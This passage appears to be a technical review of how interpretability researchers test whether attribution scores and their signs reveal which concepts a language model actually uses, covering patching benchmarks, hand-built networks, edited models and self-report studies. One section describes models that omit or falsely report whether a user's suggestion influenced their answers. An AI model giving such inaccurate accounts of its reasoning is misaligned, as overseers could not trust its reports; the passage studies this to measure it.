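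A stricter test has become more common since then. The second half of the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues requires an exact prediction instead of an effect with the right sign. One hypothesis, for example, is that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one, as people do on paper. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry, while 30 + 47 does not. If a direction holds the carry, copying its value from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. Copying the value of a direction that merely disturbs the answer would rarely produce exactly 32.

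The multiple-choice tests similarly distinguish a direction that holds the right answer's position from one that holds its letter. Suppose the right answer to one question is D, the fourth option. In another question, the options are labelled E, Z, F and L, and the right answer is F, the third. Copying a position direction from the second question into the first should produce C, while copying a letter direction should produce F. Both changes would lower the probability of D, so a positive erasure score could not show which kind of direction it was.

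Distributed alignment search, the trained method at the centre of the dispute, did best overall in these tests. On easy science questions in Llama-3.1, patching the answer's position gave the predicted result in 84% of cases at the best layer. For the carry in addition, the figure was 65% in Llama-3.1 and 35% in Gemma-2. All of these directions change the output, but the evidence that they play the hypothesised role is much stronger for the answer's position than for the carry.

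Exact predictions make an accidental match unlikely, but a trained direction could still produce the right answer through a dormant part of the hidden state. Mueller and colleagues say an advantage of patching is that it sets components only to values they would actually take. This is true when researchers patch a whole component, but patching a single direction can combine two ordinary states into one that neither prompt would produce, such as (0, 1). Arad and colleagues report that the largest gains on this half of the benchmark in the 2025 competition came from low-dimensional and non-linear projections of the hidden state. A method with more freedom in choosing its projection has more ways to reach a dormant direction, so it is more important to compare its result with a patch of the whole component.

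## Tests on models whose workings are known

When a removal test and an attribution score disagree about a feature, either could be wrong. Researchers can find out which is right if they already know how the model works. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set an image classifier's weights by hand, so they knew which pixels counted for and against each answer.

A trained model may ignore features that researchers meant it to use, so designing the images alone does not establish which features the model uses. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and it still did so when shown only the edge objects. When shown only the central objects, it did no better than guessing. An attribution method that correctly gave the central objects a score of zero would have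 looked wrong to anyone who assumed the network used them.

### A network that counts colours

The main test images contain four patches of different colours on a dark grey background. The network counts the pixels of each colour, uses the counts as logits and converts them into probabilities with softmax. Its answer is the most common colour. The answer key assigns +1 to every pixel of that colour, −1 to every pixel of the other patch colours and 0 to every background pixel.

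These signs are right only if the target output is the probability. Suppose the counts are 3, 2, 1 and 1, which gives the winning colour a probability of 0.61. Removing one of its pixels lowers this to 0.37, and removing a pixel of the second colour raises it to 0.71. Removing a rival pixel leaves the winning colour's logit at 3, so rival pixels should score zero if the target is the logit. The key is also less reliable about size than about sign, because removing the only pixel of the third colour raises the probability to just 0.64.

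The researchers rescale each set of scores so that the largest positive score is 1 and the largest negative score is −1. With aⱼ as the score of pixel j and gⱼ as its value in the key, they calculate

precision = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|aⱼ| and recall = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|gⱼ|

Precision is the share of the total attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall is how much of the key the scores cover. A method passes if its F1 score, which combines the two, is at least 0.5. The researchers first calculate these measures for all relevant pixels, ignoring signs. They then calculate them separately for positive scores, which they compare with the winning colour, and negative scores, which they compare with the competing colours.

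A method that assigns signs at random can get a perfect score when signs are ignored. Suppose an image has four winning pixels and six rival pixels, and the method gives +1 to half of each group and −1 to the other half. If signs are ignored, precision and recall are both 1. For the positive scores, precision is 2/5 and recall is 2/4, so F1 is 0.44. For the negative scores, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/6, so F1 is 0.55.

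### Why DeepSHAP's signs were wrong

DeepSHAP is a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. Zhang and colleagues plot its precision and recall without giving the values. DeepSHAP passed when they ignored the signs of its scores, with both measures high, but failed on positive scores alone and on negative scores alone, with both low. Neighbouring pixels of the same colour often received opposite signs. The researchers conclude that DeepSHAP can locate relevant features but is not effective at showing whether they count for or against the answer.

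The choice of baseline may have contributed to this failure. The researchers ran DeepSHAP with a black baseline, although the background in their images is dark grey. They had built extra channels into the model to imitate how trained networks react to unfamiliar inputs. These channels respond to any unknown colour, including black, and disturb the counts through random connections. If turning a winning pixel black removed 1 from its colour's count but added 3 through the random connections, the logit would rise by 2. A negative score would then be correct relative to black, even though the key lists +1.

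But another of their tests suggests that the baseline does not fully explain DeepSHAP's failure. In Sensitivity-N, they turned random sets of pixels black and checked whether the sum of those pixels' scores predicted the effect on the probability. DeepSHAP's scores correlated negatively with the effect, even though the test and the method both used black as the baseline. (As printed, the test correlates the scores with the remaining probability, so a negative correlation would be good. But the researchers treat higher values as better, so they presumably used the drop in probability.) Running DeepSHAP with the grey baseline would show how much of the failure remains.

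DeepSHAP did very well in a second hand-built network, where black was the true background, but the scoring ignores signs, so this result does not show that its signs are correct. The answer key gives every white pixel +1, even though removing one can either lower or raise the output. The network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after division by 30, so removing one of 100 white pixels lowers the output from 10 to 9, while removing one of 90 raises it from 0 to 29.

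### Results for other methods

The baseline also decided whether Integrated Gradients and occlusion, a form of erasure that covers small squares of the image, passed the test.

| Method | Condition | Result at F1 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | Signs ignored | Passes |
| DeepSHAP | Positive or negative scores alone | Fails both |
| Integrated Gradients | Black baseline | Fails |
| Integrated Gradients | Grey baseline | Passes |
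| Occlusion | Black baseline | Fails |
| Occlusion | Grey baseline | Passes |
| LIME | Regions from Felzenszwalb segmentation | Fails |
| LIME | Regions from Quickshift segmentation | Passes, but fails at 0.6 |
| LIME | Regions from the Segment Anything Model | Passes, also at 0.6 |
| GradCAM, IBA, ExPerturb | Winning colour only | Pass |

LIME gives each region of the image one score, so its result depends on how a separate program divides the image. A region that includes both a winning colour and a rival can only have one sign.

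GradCAM, IBA and ExPerturb assign no negative scores and highlight areas that support the answer. The researchers tested them only on the winning colour, and blurred the key to match the smooth maps these methods produce. All three had high recall, but GradCAM and ExPerturb also highlighted many other pixels, which lowered their precision. IBA was the most accurate. So a method with no negative scores can find supporting pixels better than a signed method that gets the signs wrong. But it cannot distinguish a rival colour, which counts against the answer, from the background, which has no effect.

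Occlusion can produce negative scores, but the researchers measured its effect on the logit, before softmax. Covering a rival pixel with the background colour leaves the winning colour's logit unchanged, so occlusion correctly gives that pixel a score of zero, while the key assigns it −1. The same mismatch between outputs can produce false violations in the violation test.

Zhang and colleagues also used the key to check three removal metrics, comparing each metric's ranking of eight attribution methods with the ranking from the key. With the random disturbance from unknown colours, the reported rank correlations were 0.02 for Insertion (which adds pixels to a blank image), 0.47 for Deletion and 0.65 for Sensitivity-N. Without it, they were 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs make removal metrics unreliable.

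The printed rankings give different numbers: −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 with the disturbance, and 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 without it. The change is in the same direction, but the disturbance may not be its only cause. According to the captions, the ranking with the disturbance counts only the winning colour as correct, while the one without it counts all relevant pixels and ignores signs. Some of the improvement could therefore come from no longer penalising wrong signs.

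### Editing a model to fix which explanation is faithful

Setting weights by hand is impractical for a language model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead edit facts in an existing model. Suppose they edit one copy of a model to give Berlin as the capital of France and another copy to give London. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful to the first copy, but replacing Berlin with London would make it unfaithful to that copy.

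They give both explanations to a faithfulness metric, along with the first copy of the model, and check whether the metric gives the faithful one a higher score. The share of pairs for which it does is the metric's diagnosticity:

D = (1/N) Σ 1[F(faithful explanation) > F(unfaithful explanation)]

In the main experiments, the researchers edit the model by putting the new fact in its prompt, and they write the explanations themselves to match the edits. The tasks are checking facts, completing analogies about cities, counting objects in a category, and answering questions that take several steps of reasoning.

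The table gives averages calculated from the published scores. CC-SHAP, Parcalabescu and Frank's attribution-agreement method, works both for explanations written after an answer and for reasoning written before it. Four other metrics alter the written reasoning and measure how the answer changes.

| Metric | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma-2 9B | Both, without analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing the reasoning | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
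| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Adding mistakes to the reasoning | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last column leaves out analogies because the edits often failed on them. The researchers checked the edits by testing whether the model gave a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. For analogies, it did so in fewer than half of the pairs, so CC-SHAP's highest score, 0.939 on analogies with Gemma, may mean that it scored the wrong explanation higher.

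No metric scored significantly above 0.5, the score for random guessing, in every task and model. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cases but significantly so in only five. On the multi-step questions, no metric was significantly better than guessing, but that set has only 200 examples, so a metric would need to score roughly 0.56 to pass the significance test.

The scores near zero are misleading because the formula counts ties as failures. Simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer, and the counterfactual test can give only a few different values, so the two explanations usually tie. A metric that scored each explanation 0 or 1 by coin toss would get 0.25, because the faithful explanation would get 1 and the other 0 in a quarter of cases. Zaman and Srivastava find that replacing pass-or-fail versions of four metrics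 with continuous ones raises diagnosticity in every task, from 0.030 to 0.752 in one case. Much of that gain could come from breaking ties.

### What the edited models reveal about sign

None of the metrics in this comparison requires attribution scores to be positive. The four that alter the reasoning use the absolute change in the answer's score, so a rise and a fall of the same size count equally. The researchers did not compare this with a signed version that counts only a fall.

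The results for larger models show why the direction of a metric also needs checking. In the counting task, as the Qwen model grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the score for paraphrasing rose from 0.741 to 0.936 and the score for replacing the reasoning with dots fell from 0.330 to 0.084. The two scores add up to about 1 at each size tested. The paraphrasing metric counts a small change in the answer as faithful, while the dots metric counts a large change as faithful. If one explanation makes the answer more sensitive to any alteration than another does, the two metrics will rank the two in opposite order.

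The dots metric can therefore be informative even with a score of 0.084. If ties are rare, it ranks the unfaithful explanation higher in about 92% of pairs, so reversing it would give an excellent result on this task. But the reversal would fail elsewhere, because with the smaller Qwen model from the table, the metric ranked the faithful explanation higher in 82.4% of the fact-checking pairs.

Zaman and Srivastava also tried MEMIT, an editing method that changes the model's weights. The ranking of the useful metrics depends on the editing method. The paper reports a correlation of 0.91 between the metrics' fact-checking scores under the two methods and concludes that the choice makes little difference, but the correlation is that high only because of two metrics with scores near zero. Among the other six, it is about −0.37, and the dots metric's score falls from 0.824 to 0.459.

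### NeuroFaith's comparison with rival metrics

Bhan and colleagues adapted this procedure to compare NeuroFaith with a counterfactual test and an attribution-agreement method. They report that NeuroFaith did better in six of nine settings. Their comparison covers only two-hop questions.

The result cannot support the sign rule that NeuroFaith uses for classification, because no score in the two-hop version can be negative and the researchers never erase a concept to see which way the answer moves. The result in the nine settings would be the same even if the classification formula had the wrong sign, as its printed form suggests it does.

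This is evidence that decoding can help identify a faithful explanation when researchers know what the model has been told. Even then, the editing method may favour NeuroFaith. An edit can put the name of the intermediate entity in the prompt, and the hidden states that the decoder reads can pick up the name from there. The decoder might then find the name even if the model did not use it to answer.

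### Comparing a choice with a report about it

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, study a model's self-reports about preferences they trained into it. They invented 100 characters, each with hidden weights on five attributes of a product or place, such as the price and noise of a washing machine. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose between pairs of options as each character would, but never trained it to describe those preferences. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute.

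They call a report faithful if its weights correlate with those inferred from the model's choices. This correlation measures the report's accuracy, so "accurate" would be clearer. They use "grounding" for the further requirement that the same internal process causes both the choices and the report. That requirement is closer to faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it.

The model learned to make good choices before it learned to report accurately. At an early stage of training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. At a later stage, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Atkinson and colleagues used these two stages to build 32 pairs of models. They trained a small adapter (a set of extra weights) on top of each stage to learn one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only the one built on the later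 stage reported accurately.

To find which parts of an adapter matter, the researchers turn it up gradually from zero to full strength. At each step they measure the KL divergence between the current output and the output at full strength, and use gradients to divide the total change among the adapter's parts. They do this once for choices and once for reports, which gives two lists of scores, a and b. They then calculate the cosine similarity:

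similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This measure equals 1 if the two lists have the same pattern, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. It averaged 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36).

The signs of the scores alone could not have separated the two groups. The divergence falls to zero as the adapter reaches full strength, so the parts that do most to produce the final output have the most negative scores. A rule that counted only positive scores as evidence of use would reject these parts. Measuring closeness to the final output instead of distance from it would reverse every sign but leave the similarities at 0.34 and 0.08.

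The similarity can be high even when most of the scores are negative. If three parts score (−4, −1, 0.5) for choices and (−2, −0.5, 0.25) for reports, the similarity is 1 because the two sets of scores are proportional. If the parts score (−4, 0, 0) for choices and (0, 0, −4) for reports, the similarity is 0 because each task depends on a different part, even though both of those parts have the same negative score. It still matters whether a part's two scores have the same sign, since a part that helps with choices but works against the reports lowers the similarity.

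The researchers also tested the scores by intervention. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their scores on one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the effect, which is good evidence that their two tasks share more weights.

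The result is weaker evidence that shared weights make reports accurate. In the main comparison, every accurate model was built on the later stage of training and every inaccurate one on the earlier stage, so any other difference between the stages could also have produced the result. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing 100 characters within the early model. Similarity rose with accuracy there, but the correlation was only 0.197 (confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375).

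The similarity is also a poor test of a single model. The standard deviations were 0.26 for the accurate group and 0.10 for the inaccurate group. If both groups followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 0.2 would reject about 29% of the accurate models and accept about 12% of the inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their method distinguishes groups but not individual models, yet they consider a high similarity sufficient evidence of an accurate report.

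That last claim is too strong. A model could use the same weights for both tasks and still reverse its preferences when describing them, for example by reporting a weight of +80 for noise when its choices show −80. Something like this may happen in practice, because the reports of the trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter models correlated negatively with their choices. The researchers offer only a speculative explanation for this and did not measure attribution similarity in those models.

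### How far the results carry over to ordinary models

If a method fails on a hand-built network, it does not work for every network of that kind. Zhang and colleagues use this logic and stress that passing their test doesn't prove a method reliable in general. But a failure on one network does not show how often the method fails on trained ones. The worst-case theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues has the same limit.

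For each colour channel, the hand-built network's detector computes a function that is 1 at the programmed value N and falls linearly to 0 at N − 1 and N + 1. A winning pixel sits at this peak, so making it either slightly brighter or slightly darker lowers the output. Its contribution compared with the background is positive, but its local effect has no single direction. Trained classifiers are unlikely to depend on such exact values, so results for methods that rely on local slopes apply to them less well than results about baselines.

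The researchers looked at heatmaps for VGG-16 to see whether the same problems occur in a trained network. DeepSHAP again mixed positive and negative scores on nearby pixels of one object. Some of these signs may be wrong, but the correct signs for VGG-16 are unknown, and neighbouring pixels can have opposite effects. The hand-built tests also don't cover transformers or text.

Edited language models are closer to ordinary ones, but the correct explanation of their answers is less certain. The researchers' check shows that the model assigns a higher probability to the matching explanation, but not that the fact in the prompt caused the answer. That probability is likely to be higher whenever the prompt contains the same fact as the explanation. A model may also handle a fact from its prompt differently from one it learned in training, and the changed ranking under MEMIT makes this more plausible.

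The introspection results come from an ordinary language model, but the preferences are artificially simple, with only five attributes whose effects are added together. Atkinson and colleagues repeated part of the study on Gemma-4. In the 31-billion-parameter version, accurate reports were again associated with preference information in earlier layers, but accurate reports did not appear later in training than good choices. Attribution patterns have so far been compared only in adapters on Qwen3-32B.

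## What evidence would confirm or refute the link

A positive score is evidence that a model uses a concept only if the concepts it uses score above zero more often than those it ignores. The likelihood ratio is the rate of positive scores among used concepts divided by the rate among ignored ones. If both rates are 90%, the ratio is 1 and a positive score carries no information about use. Bhan and colleagues report the share of named concepts that score above zero, but this share combines the two rates, so neither can be calculated from it.

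### What a positive score is worth

Suppose a model's explanations name 100 concepts, of which the model uses 60. If 90% of the used concepts and 50% of the unused ones score above zero, then 54 used and 20 unused concepts have positive scores. A positive score therefore raises the probability that the model uses a concept only from 0.60 to 54/74, or 0.73. If better controls cut the rate for unused concepts to 5%, only 2 of the 40 score above zero, and the probability rises to 54/56, or 0.96.

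| | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Used concepts that score above zero | 90% | 90% |
| Unused concepts that score above zero | 50% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.8 | 18 |
| Probability of use after a positive score | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Probability of use after a score of zero or less | 0.23 | 0.14 |

A 50% pass rate for unused concepts is plausible, since half of all random directions count as support in a linear model. Stricter controls would probably also reject some used concepts, but this would weaken the evidence less than accepting unused ones. If only 60% of used concepts and 5% of unused ones passed, a positive score would still raise the probability that a concept is used to 0.95.

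The same rates distort a metric like NeuroFaith's. With u as the share of named concepts that the model really uses, the expected share of positive scores without controls is

0.9u + 0.5(1 − u) = 0.5 + 0.4u

Explanations that named nothing the model uses would therefore average 0.50, and perfect ones only 0.90. An explanation that named four concepts, all scoring above zero, would get the maximum score, but if the concepts are independent, the probability that the model uses all four is only 0.28. With the controls, that probability would be 0.86.

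*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how to get the lower rate. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The paper recommends running the whole analysis on controls that lack the mechanism in question, such as a network with random weights or a randomly rotated hidden state. Twenty controls are enough for a test at the 5% level. If an unused concept behaves like the controls, its score will beat all 20 in one case out of 21, or 4.8% of the time.

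That condition often fails when concepts overlap, as "foreign affairs" and "armed conflict" do in the earlier example. The controls therefore have to include real concepts that the model ignores, and these should be as common in the texts and as easy to detect as the concepts being tested.

### Two kinds of error

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for a different kind of attribution, a language model's own statement of what its answer relied on. They added a user's suggestion ("I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure") to a question and asked the model to end its reply by naming any supplied information its answer depended on. They also asked the question four more times without the suggestion to find out whether it had mattered.

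The suggestion counts as influential if the model gave the suggested answer but repeated it in at most one of the four reruns. It counts as non-influential if the model gave a different answer, or if at least three reruns produced the suggested answer anyway. Cases in between are excluded. Failing to credit an influential suggestion is an omission, and crediting a non-influential one is a false attribution.

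The main measure, balanced accuracy, averages how often the model credits influential suggestions and how often it does not credit non-influential ones. A model that always credits the suggestion scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50, and so does one that never credits it. A method that gave every concept a positive score would also get 0.50, however many of those concepts the model used.

The table gives results for user suggestions on 1,708 questions. The likelihood ratios in the last column follow from the two published rates.

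| Model | Credits influential suggestions | Credits non-influential ones | Balanced accuracy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 | about 8 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 | 6.8 |

GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same balanced accuracy but make opposite errors. When GPT-5 mini credits a suggestion, that is almost no evidence that the suggestion mattered. When Gemini credits one, it probably did matter, although because of rounding the true likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 17. Gemini also omits 92% of the influential suggestions, so an omission is almost no evidence that a suggestion had no influence. A study of attribution signs should therefore publish both error rates, since neither balanced accuracy nor the likelihood ratio is enough by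 itself.

The last row shows a model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on its own answers, after replacing each closing statement with one that matched the measured influence. Learning the format alone was not enough, since balanced accuracy on a smaller test set was 0.50 when they shuffled the statements among the training examples and 0.86 when the statements were correctly matched.

Their results also show why the unused cases must resemble the used ones. A trivial rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree has a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.89, because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. Among answers that agree with the suggestion, the rule can only score 0.50. The trained Qwen3-8B reaches 0.74 on these answers in the large question set, which is much better evidence that its statements reflect whether the suggestion influenced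 it.

A test of signs would need to change this measure in two ways. Zhou and colleagues count a suggestion as non-influential if it makes the model move away from the suggested answer, so their labels cannot distinguish suppression from no effect. They also point out that information can reinforce an answer the model would have given anyway. The labels miss this because they measure only whether the answer depends on the information, not whether the model uses it internally.

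### Why "correlates with faithfulness" is not enough

A researcher might test whether positive attribution scores go with high faithfulness on an accepted metric, but the result would depend on the metric. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common metrics (sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity) can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in the model's output that the scores predict and the change that researchers observe.

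The proof uses a model whose output is 20 when all four of its features are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two highest-scoring features count as the explanation.

| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
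| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, so its infidelity is 0. But the features interact: removing the last two together lowers the output by 19, while removing them separately lowers it by only 2 and 1. Comprehensiveness therefore gives the bottom row the best score and ranks the three explanations in the opposite order from infidelity. Any property that correlated perfectly with faithfulness under one metric would have a rank correlation of −1 with it under the other.

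All twelve scores in the table are positive, so the share of positive scores is 100% for every explanation and gives no basis for choosing between them under any of the metrics.

The example is artificial and doesn't show how often such reversals happen in practice. In Liu and colleagues' tests on general attention models, for instance, comprehensiveness and the violation ratio ranked the methods almost identically. But a reported correlation between sign and faithfulness can't be tested unless the researcher names the metric.

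A link between positive scores and comprehensiveness could also follow from the definition of the metric alone. Suppose removing one feature lowers the output by 0.3 and removing another raises it by 0.3. Comprehensiveness gives the first feature +0.3 and the second −0.3, so explanations that list supporting features score higher. The prediction gap on important features, another of the eight metrics that Shanklin and colleagues compare, uses the absolute change and gives both features 0.3.

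Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is not fully defined until someone decides what an explanation claims. Their main case is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the decision. In one example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either unlisted factor would help the applicant most, because it would remove the whole 4.

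All four factors count towards the rejection and have positive scores, so the sign does not determine which two belong in the notice. The choice depends on whether the notice is meant to divide up responsibility for the score or to point out what the applicant should check. Anyone testing the link between sign and faithfulness has to decide which purpose applies before seeing the results.

### Agreement and validity

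Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give a definition that is specific enough to test. They call an attribution faithful, for a stated set of interventions, if it meets two conditions. Agreement requires that the scores predict the effect of each intervention within a tolerance ξ:

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

An intervention is valid only if the model was trained on the kind of altered state it creates. Replacing a word with a mask token meets this requirement if the model saw masked words during training. The requirement rules out the unfamiliar inputs that distort other removal tests.

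Agreement between the predicted and observed change in output is usually a stricter test than a matching sign. If a score predicts that removing a feature will lower the output by 3 and it falls by 0.1, the sign is right but the prediction is poor. For small effects, agreement can be more lenient. With a tolerance of 0.3, a predicted fall of 0.1 agrees with an observed rise of 0.1. Agreement guarantees the right sign only when the observed change is larger than the tolerance, so a test of signs should exclude effects no larger than the tolerance.

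Madsen and colleagues built a language model, Steerling-8B, to satisfy these conditions. A layer near the end expresses each token's logit as a sum of contributions from labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. Deleting a concept's term from the sum changes the logit by exactly that concept's contribution. The score and the effect therefore agree perfectly, but only because they are the same number, which makes this check circular in the way that Ju and colleagues describe. Rewriting the prompt to remove the concept would be more informative.

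The case for the model's word-level scores is weaker. Madsen and colleagues compute them with Integrated Gradients, using the mask token as the baseline. They describe the path from mask to word as one that the model was trained on, but training covers only the two ends of the path, not the embeddings between them. Integrated Gradients scores also don't necessarily predict what happens when one word is masked, so neither condition is guaranteed.

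The test has to specify the output, because a concept's score can differ in sign between outputs of the same model. In a steering experiment, subtracting the concept "academic and commercial publishing" lowered the logits of publishing words but raised those of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", so the concept's score is positive for some words and negative for others.

Madsen and colleagues also distinguish between correctly predicting a variable's effect and correctly labelling the variable. If a variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender, its score can exactly predict the effect of every intervention on that variable while the label misdescribes what the model used. Agreement and validity alone would not reveal this, but researchers could detect it by changing the gender in a text, leaving the sport the same, and checking whether the variable changes.

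### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Researchers could test the link by training a language model to mark customer complaints as urgent or not. "Injury" and "legal threat" would make a complaint more urgent, "already resolved" would make it less urgent, and "late delivery" and "discount code" would make no difference. Each complaint would have 32 versions, one for each combination of the five concepts, so that the model could not use one concept as a proxy for another. Researchers would then train many such models with different rules, so that "injury" affected urgency in some models but not in others, and compare the attributions for "injury" between the two groups.

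A model can ignore features that its designers meant it to use, as in the two-object images of Zhang and colleagues, so the researchers would check each concept's effect on the trained model. Each complaint provides 16 pairs of texts that differ only in "injury". If including the concept consistently raises the probability of "urgent", the concept supports that output, and if it consistently lowers the probability, the concept suppresses it. If the direction varies between pairs, no single sign can be right, and the concept belongs in a "mixed" group. These labels would satisfy validity because they would come from ordinary texts like those in the training data.

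The attribution scores would come from a different intervention than the labels, such as erasing a concept vector from the hidden states. This would avoid a circular test and keep errors such as the subspace-patching illusion out of the labels. The researchers would state the output (the probability or the logit of "urgent") and the baseline (the same complaint without the concept) in advance and use them for both measurements. They would repeat the scoring with 20 random directions and with the matched concepts that the model ignores.

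The number of unused concepts limits how precise the result can be. If 5 of 100 unused concepts score above the threshold, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 2% to 11%. With a true-positive rate of 90%, the likelihood ratio could be between 8 and about 40. If 20 of 400 score above the threshold, the interval for the false-positive rate narrows to between 3% and 8%.

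The last step is to compare the sign with the size of the score, because a large score may be informative whatever its sign. The next table uses invented results for 40 supporting, 20 suppressing and 40 unused concepts. A score is "large" if its absolute value is greater than that of every random direction's score.

| Rule for accepting a concept | Used concepts accepted | Unused concepts accepted | Supporting concepts accepted | All other concepts accepted |
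|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above zero | 65% | 50% | 95% | 35% |
| Large score of either sign | 90% | 5% | 90% | 33% |
| Large positive score | 60% | 2.5% | 90% | 1.7% |

In this example, the size of the score better indicates whether the model uses a concept. Also requiring a positive sign would exclude concepts that suppress the answer, which the model uses too. But finding the concepts that support the answer requires both size and sign, because selecting by size alone would include a third of the concepts that don't support it.

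### Results that would count for or against each claim

**The non-negativity claim.** Researchers could compare a signed method's scores with their absolute values and with a version that sets negative scores to zero. The absolute values can't contain more information than the signed scores, but a version of the claim could still hold for existing methods. If attention weights or squared gradients separated used from unused concepts better than signed methods did, even with the signed scores ranked by absolute value, non-negative methods would be the better choice for that task. The general claim would fail if models reliably used "already resolved" as evidence against urgency and a signed method showed this, since non-negative scores can't show that a feature counts against a prediction.

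A likelihood ratio whose confidence interval starts at 10 or higher would strongly support the claim that a positive score indicates use, provided it held against matched concepts and in several families of models. A ratio of 10 raises a probability of 0.60 to 0.94. If the upper end of the interval were below 2, a positive score would raise 0.60 to less than 0.75, which would refute the claim for practical purposes. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, so researchers should choose them before testing. Large positive scores would also have to indicate use more reliably than large negative ones. Otherwise, the evidence would come from the size of the score and not its sign.

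A separate test with suppressing concepts is needed to check the converse, that a score of zero or less means the model does not use the concept. In the first invented example, suppose a quarter of the used concepts suppress the answer and all of these score below zero, while the other rates stay the same. The probability that the model uses a concept with a score of zero or less is then 0.49 instead of 0.23.

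The direction claim is partly a definition, which experiments cannot refute. Experiments can show whether a method meets the standard this definition sets and whether that standard is useful. A method's signs should match the labels for both supporting and suppressing concepts, and researchers should average the match rates for the two groups to get balanced accuracy. If 80% of the concepts with an effect are supporting, a method that always gives positive scores is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

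The standard would be useful if methods with fewer sign errors also better predicted the effects of interventions not used in the scoring or the labels, such as removing two concepts at once. It would be much less useful if a large share of concepts fell into the mixed group, or if deleting and masking the same words often moved the output in opposite directions. No method could then give those concepts a generally correct sign.

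Even a clear success would not show that the named concepts are the only good explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that several incompatible explanations can fit a model equally well, particularly when redundant parts of the network can each produce the same behaviour. If two different lists of concepts pass the same tests, the paper advises reporting both.
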